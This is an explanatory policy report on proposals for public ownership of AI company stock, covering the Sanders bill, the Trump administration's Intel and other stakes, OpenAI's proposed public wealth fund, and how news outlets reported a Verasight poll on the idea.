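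*The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) describes widely varying deals, including a $400 million investment in MP Materials, which mines the rare earths used in magnets, and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives the government a say in certain company decisions. Nine deals with quantum computing firms were closer to outlines than signed agreements. Only the development bank has clear legal authority to own stock, under rules that Congress wrote for projects in developing countries.

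After the financial crisis of 2008, the government held about 92% of the insurer AIG and 60% of General Motors, according to Patterson and Mallaby in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a CFR podcast. Congress had approved the rescue money and created a special inspector general to oversee it, and the government sold its last shares in both companies within about five years. The current deals have no comparable oversight and no planned end.

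### Who paid for the Intel stake?

Intel accounts for about a third of the $26.7 billion. In August 2025 Intel announced that it would issue 433.3 million new shares to the government at $20.47 each, a 9.9% stake for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants that the government had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid. The CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, provided $5.7 billion, and a program to make secure chips for the military provided $3.2 billion.

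Trump said the United States had paid nothing for the shares, while Intel called the deal an $8.9 billion investment. Intel did receive the cash, but the government had already awarded it that money without requiring stock in return. For Intel's other shareholders, the deal was a small version of what Sanders wants, because their share of the company shrank and they got little that the government had not already promised.

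Intel's lawyers say the board secured the immediate release of the grants in return. The government also gave up its right to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant or to share in profits under it, so its new claim on Intel's profits replaced an earlier one.

Intel may have had little choice. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes court papers that WIRED uncovered, including notes of a call in which a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The board's minutes record that the terms were not attractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later. An Intel shareholder is suing the board and the department, alleging that the board gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms. A judge is due to hear the case on December 10.

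If the shareholder is right, the Intel deal was close to a compulsory transfer that no law provided for. Under the Sanders bill, companies would at least know the terms in advance, and the terms would be the same for every large AI company.

The government got much less control over Intel than Sanders wants it to have over AI companies. It has no board seat and has agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. It can buy another 5% at $20 a share, but only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies.

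### What has the public received from Intel?

The government's Intel stake has done very well on paper. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the shares were worth about $61 billion on June 22 and about $24 billion in early November, which is still 2.7 times what the government put in. The June figure alone would give a very optimistic idea of what public ownership can earn.

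If the government could have sold everything at the November price, it would have raised about $70 for each American, but in practice it could not have. About a third of the shares are in escrow, and the government receives them only if Intel meets targets in the military chip program. Selling the rest quickly would push the price down. Jonathan Hillman, who runs CFR's list, told Patterson and Mallaby that officials are paying very little attention to how they will sell the stakes.

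Any income would go back to the government. Schena, who studies sovereign wealth funds at Tufts University, notes that nobody has assigned it to a particular purpose, such as helping workers who lose their jobs to AI. Federal budget rules treat buying stock as spending and have hardly any way to record a gain. Roytburg found that no budget document showed the rise in Intel's value.

Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to Trump, said the Intel deal was "like a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund". For now, the deal lacks the main features of one. Such funds normally have laws that set out where their money comes from and when the government may withdraw it.

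### OpenAI's offer

OpenAI proposed a more formal arrangement on April 6, 2026, two months before Sanders announced his plan. Its 13-page paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), included a Public Wealth Fund that would give citizens a share in the growth from AI. The fund would be managed nationally, and some of its first assets would come from AI companies, according to *OpenAI proposes robot taxes wealth fund four day work week*. It would hold long-term investments in AI companies and other businesses, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Altman called the paper a starting point rather than a prescription, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

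Altman had been making a similar case in private since early 2025. Nolan (2026), in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*, reports that the June discussions were about AI companies donating stock, with industry estimates between 1% and 5%. On July 2 the Financial Times reported that Altman was suggesting 5% from every leading AI company (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). At a valuation of $852 billion, OpenAI's 5% would be worth $42.6 billion.

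Companies would give up much less under Altman's plan than under the Sanders bill. A company with 100 shares would issue about 5.3 new ones to give the fund 5% under Altman's plan, and 100 to give it 50% under the Sanders bill. A voluntary gift would also avoid most of the constitutional objections to the Sanders bill, because the government wouldn't be taking the shares. Congress would probably still have to pass a law allowing the government to hold them.

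It is less clear how long the money would last. The Fulcrum's essay describes Altman's plan as temporary, with the government selling all the stock over ten years. If the stock started at $800 billion and did not change in value, the sales would bring in $80 billion a year, or about $235 per American, until the stock ran out. OpenAI's April paper does not seem to include such a sale, so this may be a later version of the idea or the essay's interpretation of it.

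### From Trump's remarks to December

Trump took up the idea on June 5, four days after Sanders announced his plan. He told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", making the public a partner of the AI companies, and said he had spoken to all the companies. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that Trump also expected people to like AI better if they benefited from it. Later in June he said stakes in AI companies would make Americans rich, according to Hale (2026) in *'It would make 'em rich'*. Vice President JD Vance indicated that month that the White House would support owning AI stock.

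A person close to Anthropic told the Financial Times that Trump's announcement had surprised the company and that it was not discussing a stake with the administration.

Very little seems to have come of these statements. By early December 2026, no leading AI developer appeared to have given stock to the government, and Trump had not published a plan for a fund. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced the company's most visible step since July, which was to award grants to 14 independent projects that explore ideas like those in its April paper. A House bill to renew the Defense Production Act, a law on industry and national security, would set legal rules for the administration's stakes but would not require AI companies to hand over stock.

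### How Alaska and Norway do it

Alaska began saving part of its oil revenue in the Alaska Permanent Fund in 1976. The fund now holds about $91 billion and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The dividend passed $3,200 in 2022 and is $1,200 this year, according to Schena. The fund also helps pay for the state's budget, particularly when oil prices are low.

Sanders often compares his plan with Alaska's, but Alaska's fund holds far more money per person. It has about $123,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 residents, six times what the Sanders fund would hold for each American. Alaska's dividend this year is about 1% of that $123,000, while Sanders's $1,000 dividend would take nearly 5% of his fund.

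Norway set up its fund in 1990 to invest oil and gas revenue. The fund now owns more than $2 trillion of assets, or over $390,000 per citizen, according to the British magazine Prospect. The government spends part of the returns through its ordinary budget, which supports a generous welfare state, and makes no yearly payment to individuals. The fund now contributes more to that budget than oil profits do, according to The Fulcrum.

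### Oil money and AI stock

Oil gives Alaska and Norway cash every year, which they invest in other assets. If oil became worthless, they would still own those assets. Sanders's fund would start with stock and have to wait for cash. Its original holdings would all be in one industry, so a collapse in AI stocks would hit them all at once.

Some of those companies lose a lot of money. OpenAI's own documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Investors value such a company for what it might earn later, and their expectations can change quickly. The 60% fall in Intel's stock took less than five months.

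Spreading the money across many industries, as OpenAI's April paper suggests, would reduce this risk. But a fund meant to protect people from AI would do so better if it owned mostly AI stock. If AI replaced many workers, the companies behind it would probably be very profitable, and the fund would pay most when people needed it most. If AI disappointed investors, the payments would fall, but more people would still have their jobs.

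Neither fund would provide nearly enough protection for workers who lose their jobs. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect. The full $350 billion payout from Sanders's fund would replace about 3% of that, and the payout from 5% of six AI companies would replace about 0.3%. Alaska's fund took six years to make its first payment, so a new fund might come too late for the first people to lose their jobs.

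The United States runs a large budget deficit, so it has no surplus to put into a fund. The Fulcrum's essay proposes selling ten-year government bonds and investing the proceeds in the stock market. This works only if stocks earn more than the interest on the bonds. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was lower at the end of 2009 than at the end of 1999, which contradicts the essay's claim that American index funds have risen over every period of five to ten years.

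### Five questions for any fund

Schena lists five questions the government would have to settle before setting up a fund to offset the harm AI might do. The table compares the three plans on these questions.

| Question | Sanders bill | Trump administration's deals | OpenAI's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the government get the stock? | A compulsory tax paid in new shares | Separate negotiations, with pressure in Intel's case | Donations from companies |
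| Who chooses the companies? | Congress, by setting a revenue threshold | Officials in each agency | Undecided, though Altman wants all leading AI companies to give |
| Where does the money come from? | Existing owners, through dilution | Mostly federal funds, including grants already promised | The donating companies' owners |
| How does the fund earn income? | Dividends, and perhaps sales | Dividends or sales, with no set use | Returns on a mix of investments |
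| What if the stock falls? | Payments shrink | Taxpayers could lose what they put in | Payments shrink, but less if the fund has diversified |

Sanders has settled more of these questions than Trump or Altman, mainly because he has written a 38-page bill. His plan is weakest on income, since many of the companies pay small dividends or none. Trump's deals are weakest on the choice of companies, because an official who can pick one chipmaker over another can reward friends. CFR's list is the closest thing to a public record of those choices.

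Schena raises a problem that none of the three plans solves. Owning AI stock would not by itself make AI companies pay for the damage they cause, because someone would still have to direct the money to the people harmed. Sanders leaves that decision to future Congresses, and an equal payment to everyone would give a laid-off programmer the same amount as a programmer who got a raise.

### Would the government go easy on its own companies?

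A government that owns AI stock loses money when regulation makes AI companies less profitable. Prospect points to Norway, which has strong environmental policies at home but still licenses new oil and gas projects in the Arctic. It suggests that Altman may see 5% as a bargain price for insurance against strict rules.

The government already has a similar conflict, because it collects 21% of corporate profits in tax. But a tax applies to every industry, so if customers moved from AI to something else, the government would still collect from whoever they paid. A fund full of AI stock would just lose value, and the share price would show the cost of a new rule the same day.

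The government's conflict of interest grows with the size of its stake. A safety rule that cut AI companies' value by 10% would cost the government about $80 billion if it owned 5% of six companies. The same fall would cost Sanders's fund $700 billion. Sanders would give the shares to a commission with a duty to promote public safety, which should help. But voters who relied on a yearly payment might object to rules that threatened it. Nearly all respondents in Verasight's poll supported safety disclosure, but they were not receiving such a payment.

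David Sacks, a technology investor and formerly Trump's adviser on AI, worries more about how the government would use its power. He wrote that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way, and that a government in control of AI could watch citizens, enforce political conformity and rewrite history. He admitted that the Sanders plan appeals even to conservatives, and blamed this on AI executives who had frightened people about jobs. "I could almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax," he wrote, according to Ma. Steve Bannon, another former Trump adviser, has called for the government to force AI companies to hand over half of their stock.

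Sacks's argument applies more to control than to ownership. Half of the votes and board seats would give the government a great deal of influence over what a chatbot tells people, but a 5% stake without votes would give it almost none. The government can also interfere without owning anything, as it did in June when it used an export-control order to shut foreigners out of Anthropic's models. Anthropic was able to tell the public about that order, though, while a director appointed by a public commission could influence a company without the public knowing.

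### Rescuing companies that should fail

Lichtenberg calls a public stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars "a bailout in a blazer". That description would be fair if the government bought the stock, because the companies would receive public money. But Altman has offered to give stock away, and Sanders would require companies to hand it over, so neither plan would initially give them public money.

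The danger comes later, because a government that owns part of a struggling company has a reason to save it and can do so without a formal rescue. Mallaby cites a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick urged technology leaders, including Elon Musk and Tim Cook, to consider Intel when they needed chips. Mallaby suspects that Altman wants similar help. If investors believe the government will steer contracts to OpenAI, they will pay more for its stock when it goes public. Patterson, his co-host, doubts that OpenAI needs the support, since it can easily raise capital.

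Hillman gives the best reply to this objection. Governments rescue important companies whether or not they own stock, so taxpayers already bear some of the losses, and a stake lets them share in the recovery. In 1980 the government received warrants (rights to buy stock at a fixed price) when it rescued the carmaker Chrysler, and made a good profit on them. But this argument is stronger for demanding stock in return for a rescue than for taking it from companies that have not asked for help.

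### Political interference

Finance economists tend to think that government shareholders are bad for companies. The Cato Institute describes a Kent Clark group survey in which 46% agreed that government stakes measurably harm a company's performance. Nearly 60% agreed that such stakes substantially harm corporate governance, the way owners and directors hold managers to account. Weighting the answers by each economist's confidence raised these figures to 67% and 82%.

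Cato says a clear majority of the economists expects worse performance, but that is true only when the responses are weighted. Without the weights, slightly less than half agreed. The result on governance is stronger, since only 3% disagreed.

Cato says this happens because politicians press companies to keep factories open and workers employed, especially before elections. But it thinks a sovereign wealth fund with small stakes and no votes would have little effect on performance. Altman's 5% could fit that description if the shares had no votes. The Sanders fund clearly would not, because Sanders wants the public to influence the companies.

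Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker defend that influence in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026). They argue that the real question is whether the public will have a say in how a handful of companies change work and public debate. They point out that governments elsewhere own all or part of well-known companies, including Volkswagen and Renault, and say this ownership has limited the movement of jobs abroad. They criticize Trump's deals for involving almost no public debate, not for giving the government stock.

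Both sides expect public owners to care about jobs as well as profits, but they disagree about whether that is a fault. Someone who wants a say over AI companies should find Wilkins and Tucker persuasive, while someone who mainly wants a yearly payment has more reason to listen to Cato, because a company that keeps workers it does not need will pay smaller dividends. Sanders promises both influence and income, but his commission would sometimes have to choose between them.

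Officials' personal investments can also affect their decisions. Roytburg reports that, according to ethics filings, accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel stock in March, after his administration's stake had pushed up the price. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage the assets in a trust. The Sanders bill would bar commissioners from owning stock in the companies they oversee, but the rule would not cover the president who appoints them.

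### Can a company buy goodwill with stock?

Giving away 5% of OpenAI might pay for itself. The owners would keep 95%, so they would come out ahead if the government's goodwill raised the company's value by more than about 5.3%. A few large contracts or a milder safety law could be worth that much. Nolan similarly argues that a gift made before OpenAI sells shares to the public would cost relatively little and earn a lot of political favor.

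A company might also give because it fears the consequences of refusing. Either way, companies that do not give could suffer. If OpenAI donated stock and Anthropic did not, officials would have a financial reason to prefer OpenAI when buying AI services or deciding which models to restrict. Altman's suggestion that every leading company give the same share would reduce this problem, but he cannot make his rivals agree.

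Congress could pass a law requiring every large AI company to give a 5% stake in nonvoting shares to a fund with fixed payment rules. No company could then earn favors by giving, and Cato's main worry about interference would largely disappear. Owners could still sue over the taking of their property, as they could under the Sanders bill, and the fund would pay each American closer to $100 a year than $1,000. Verasight could test whether people would accept the smaller transfer by asking half of a new sample about 5% and the other half about 50%.

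## How did the media and politicians respond to the poll?

News outlets generally reported the 69% figure correctly, but many misdescribed the question or the people who answered it. Several also said support was growing, although Verasight had measured it only once. Sanders cited the figure the day after CNBC reported it, and he appears to be the only prominent politician to have done so. President Trump, Vice President Vance and Sam Altman responded to Sanders's plan before Verasight published its results.

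### How the stock question became the story

Verasight first presented the survey as a story about regulation. Its June 29 write-up began with the dispute over Anthropic's models, moved on to safety rules and ended with the stock transfer. The write-up seems to have attracted little attention for almost two weeks.

CNBC reported the stock result on Sunday, July 12. The article's web address, which probably follows the original headline, includes the phrases "majority of US workers" and "tech layoffs", and both ideas soon appeared elsewhere. Verasight also issued a press release whose title described "staggering public support" for AI regulation and stock transfers. *A Majority of Americans Now Support Seizing Wealth From AI Industry* (Landymore, 2026), an article on the technology site Futurism, links to both the CNBC article and the press release.

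The Next Web and Human Resources Director, a trade magazine for personnel managers, ran stories on the same day as CNBC. Futurism and the investment trade site InvestmentNews followed on July 14. TechRadar published two articles, the second on July 17, and Fortune ran an essay on July 31 that mentioned the poll.

Some of these outlets seem to have relied on a shared summary instead of Verasight's questions. In Human Resources Director, Tilo reported that 89% wanted companies to publish the results of "all internal safety testing". TechRadar's *‘The fate of humanity must not be decided behind closed doors’* uses the same phrase, and InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026) also refers to internal testing. Verasight's question did not include the words "all" or "internal", and it covered only the companies' most powerful systems.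 Three outlets are unlikely to have made the same change independently, so they probably took it from the press release or CNBC.

Gizmodo was more careful in *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan*. It printed the full question that named Sanders and noted that strong support was three points higher in that version, even though total support was lower. Gizmodo published the article early on July 13, and within hours Loosley (2026), in *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, reposted it to a mailing list at the Australian National University.

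### What Verasight's chief executive said

According to Landymore, Benjamin Leff told CNBC that the public sees AI sovereign funds as "a tool to distribute the gains from the AI industry" to the rest of society. The Next Web repeated the remark but said this framing was "doing a lot of work". The caution was justified because Verasight did not ask people why they supported the transfer.

Verasight reported that support was largely even across income and education levels, though it gave no figures. That fits Leff's comment about society as a whole better than the idea that people mainly wanted money for themselves.

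Leff also emphasized agreement between the parties. InvestmentNews paraphrased him as saying that the findings reflect bipartisan support for sharing AI's economic benefits. The quotation in Tilo's article is a similar claim about federal oversight and transparency. The results by party in Verasight's write-up support the claim about oversight much better than the claim about sharing wealth.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
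|---|---|---|---|
| Publish safety test results | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
| Third-party evaluation | 91% | 87% | 4 points |
| Government power to block a release | 83% | 80% | 3 points |
| Stock transfer, proposed by "a Senator" | 82% | 59% | 23 points |

A majority of Republicans supported the transfer in that version, so "bipartisan" is a defensible description. The word is harder to defend for the version that named Sanders, in which 48% of Republicans supported the transfer. TechRadar still interpreted the small drop in total support, from 69% to 64%, as a sign of bipartisan desire to redistribute AI wealth.

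### Checking the coverage against the results

The table compares six claims from the coverage with Verasight's results page.

| Claim | Where it appeared | What the results page shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,690 people produced the 69% | The Next Web, Tilo | 849 people did; the other 841 read Sanders's name |
| Verasight asked about "forcing" companies | The Next Web, Landymore, TechRadar | The question used "require" |
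| Verasight asked about a "sovereign wealth fund" | The Next Web, Gizmodo, Schena | The question described "a fund owned by the American public" |
| The respondents were employees | Landymore, Tilo, Cawley | They were adults, with or without jobs |
| Support was growing | InvestmentNews, TechRadar, Cawley | Verasight asked once |
| Trust in companies had collapsed | Tilo | Many people distrusted AI companies, but there is no earlier figure |

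The mistake about sample size makes the 69% look slightly more precise than it is. Calling the respondents employees is also a mistake, since roughly four in ten American adults do not have a job, but a poll of employees might have found a similar result. Support was higher among people of working age. When Verasight left out Sanders's name, about 71% of people under 65 supported the transfer, assuming each age group's share of the sample matched its share of the population.

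The word "employees" is more misleading about why people supported the transfer. Readers who think only workers answered will find it natural to attribute the result to layoffs, as much of the coverage did, and will not wonder why most retired people also supported it.

The claims that support grew are more serious, because they describe a change that nobody measured. TechRadar's headline refers to a "surge in support", and InvestmentNews wrote that public support "grows", but neither gives an earlier figure. InvestmentNews described the poll question more accurately than most, using the words "requiring" and "a public fund", but it called Sanders a Democrat. He is an independent who usually votes with the Democrats.

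### "Forcing" and "seizing"

"Forcing" is a reasonable description of a law that requires companies to hand over stock, but it sounds harsher than the poll's question, and "seizing", in Landymore's headline, sounds harsher still. The Middle Eastern news site Al Bawaba then went further with *Americans looking to seize wealth from AI industry* (2026), although respondents had only said whether they supported someone else's proposal.

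The Next Web warned about this kind of wording, suggesting that people will answer differently when asked whether companies should be "forced" to hand over stock than when asked to weigh the costs. The example is wrong because Verasight's question used "require", not "forced". The broader warning is still sound because the question left out the trade-offs, and "require" may have drawn more support than "force" would have.

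### Did trust collapse?

According to Tilo's headline, the fund had won major support "as corporate trust collapses". The article's evidence is that 43% of respondents thought AI companies propose regulations mainly to benefit themselves, and that 30% trusted the government more to judge whether a model is safe. These figures show suspicion of AI companies at the time of the poll. To show a collapse, Verasight would need an earlier survey in which trust was much higher.

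The second figure is also less striking when reported in full. Verasight asked specifically about Anthropic, but Tilo's article referred to "prominent AI developers" and left out the 56% who said they did not know enough to have an opinion.

The survey is even weaker evidence that trust in companies generally has collapsed. Nearly twice as many respondents thought banks do more good than harm as thought they do more harm than good. Some people also trust AI more than they trust its makers. 45% said they trust AI tools to give them accurate information, while only 9% thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were mainly meant to protect the public.

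### An academic's essay in Fortune

Fortune's July 31 article was Schena's essay on sovereign wealth funds, republished from The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. The essay mentions the poll only in its opening paragraphs.

Fortune's headline began with the warning from 16 Nobel laureates that AI could displace workers, then presented Sanders's fund as a possible answer. Sanders had announced his plan six weeks before the laureates' letter came out, and the letter did not mention a fund, but a reader of the headline could easily conclude that he was responding to the laureates or that they liked his plan. Schena himself presents the bill and the letter as separate signs of concern about AI.

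Schena describes the poll question less accurately. He writes that respondents were asked about a sovereign wealth fund, which he defines as a government-run fund that invests surplus state revenue. Verasight mentioned neither the government nor surplus revenue, and some people who like the idea of public ownership might have been less keen on a government-run fund. But Schena avoids the mistake about sample size by attributing the result to the Americans "who were asked this question".

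### Is public ownership now mainstream?

The Next Web concluded that an idea that "sounded radical a year ago" was now a majority position. It called this a shift in the Overton window, the range of policies the public considers acceptable. In its view, people now disagree only about what form the public's claim on AI profits should take.

A single poll is weak evidence for that, particularly when respondents had to judge a new proposal on the spot. CNBC's own July poll on the Trump administration's stakes in companies points the other way. Opinion Today (2026), a newsletter that collects polls, listed CNBC's story about it on July 21 under a headline about voters being "wary of government ownership in companies". The two polls covered different policies, so their results do not contradict each other, but people who saw only one headline would get very different ideas of what Americans want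 depending on which one they saw.

The idea was also older than The Next Web suggests. InvestmentNews cites a 2021 essay in which Altman, the head of a leading AI company, proposed an "American Equity Fund". Companies above a certain value would contribute shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year, and every adult would receive cash and stock. If a company issued new shares to do this, its original owners would own half of it after about 28 years. Sanders wants to transfer half to the public at once.

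Interest from people as different as Sanders, Altman and Trump is better evidence than the poll's 69% figure that public ownership has become mainstream. Their interest means voters are likely to hear more about the idea, but it does not show that the public has settled on it.

### Other readings of the result

Cawley's article carries the summary line "Public support for AI appears to be running out." But wanting to own half of an AI company is weak evidence of opposition to AI, because the shares are worth more if the technology succeeds. Half of Verasight's respondents also said that AI had made their daily lives easier. Many people may dislike how the industry distributes its profits without wanting less AI.

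InvestmentNews suggested that the conversation was moving beyond AI's risks and toward sharing its gains, but Verasight's results give little reason to think so. Safety disclosure had 20 points more support than the stock transfer, and more than twice as many people strongly supported it.

The result could also be a sign of zero-sum thinking, the belief that one group can gain only what another loses. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation had accused Blue Rose Research of encouraging that belief in an earlier survey, and Verasight's question might seem to do the same, since the companies would give up half of their stock to the public. The transfer is zero-sum on the day it happens, because every share issued to the fund dilutes the existing owners, but someone could support it and still expect AI to make everyone richer.

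Verasight did not ask whether AI companies' gains come at other people's expense. In the closest question, 63% said the companies had made no difference to their own finances, so most respondents did not think the AI boom had cost them money personally. The Next Web was closer to what the evidence supports when it wrote that polling "captures the resentment better than it captures the remedy". Respondents could accept or reject one remedy but could not say that they would prefer another.

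Verasight asked whether the prices investors pay for stocks account for the risk of regulation and stock transfers. The answer depends on whether public support makes the Sanders bill more likely to pass. An investor who thought there was a 2% chance of losing half of a stock's value to the bill would pay about 1% less for the stock. The 69% support in the poll would have little effect on that calculation unless it changed the minds of many members of Congress.

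### Sanders and "my bill"

On July 13 Sanders wrote on X that "69% of Americans support my bill" and shared CNBC's report, according to Webull. The 64% from the version that named him is the better figure for a bill he calls his own. He may have just repeated the number CNBC emphasized.

Both figures measure support for a one-sentence summary rather than the whole bill. Sanders could accurately have said that 64% of Americans supported his proposal to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund, which would still have been a good result for him.

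The figure does not seem to have become a lasting part of Sanders' case. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that by September he was calling for a pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. He argued that AI company leaders had admitted they were losing control of a dangerous technology. That argument supports stopping the most advanced AI, whereas the wealth fund would pay the public more as AI companies grew.

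### Responses to the plan, before the results

Webull's story describes the poll and, a few paragraphs later, includes reactions from several well-known people to Sanders's plan, not the poll. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks attacked the plan on the morning of June 5 and Trump spoke in favor of the basic idea hours later, 13 days before polling began.

Altman had asked to see Sanders that same week. Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public*, describe a meeting of nearly an hour in Sanders's Senate office. Altman said he could not support a 50% stake but wanted to work with Sanders to promote public ownership in general.

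Trump told reporters at the time that the economic views of his voters and Sanders's voters "aren't that far apart". Verasight's results later gave that claim some support, since 59% of Republicans backed the transfer when they were not told whose idea it was. The White House does not appear to have used that figure to defend a public stake to skeptical Republicans.

Vance said that Trump supported giving Americans a stake in AI companies and preferred "pre-distribution" to giving away cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Pre-distribution means giving people assets that can earn income, such as shares, instead of taxing profits later and paying them out. Elon Musk said that direct cash payments would be better. David Schwartz, chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, argued that Sanders's plan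 was an attack on free speech, presumably because public directors could influence chatbots' answers.

### Congress, AI companies and the midterms

There are few other known political uses of the poll. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts included "sharing the AI wealth" among the six priorities of his AI Accountability Agenda, but The Next Web, which mentions the agenda alongside the poll, does not say that one influenced the other. The Sanders bill does not seem to have gained any cosponsors because of the poll. No AI company appears to have responded to it publicly, and no candidate in the November midterms seems to have campaigned prominently on it. Some candidates may have cited it in speeches, local advertisements or fundraising emails that the national press did not cover.

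Candidates had reasons not to cite the poll. Few voters named AI as a top issue, and using the figure would have linked a candidate to Sanders, whose name reduced support among Republicans. Verasight also had no results for individual states or districts. Candidates in close races would have had more use for the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveys, which covered 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts. Those surveys, listed by Opinion Today, found large majorities in both parties for proposals to regulate AI.

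AI did enter some campaigns through local disputes. Cappelletti and Kim report that Democrats in Michigan clashed over Governor Gretchen Whitmer's appearance with Altman at the site of a major data center. A data center concerns nearby voters more immediately than who owns OpenAI's stock, and a candidate can take a position on the data center without endorsing a $7 trillion fund.
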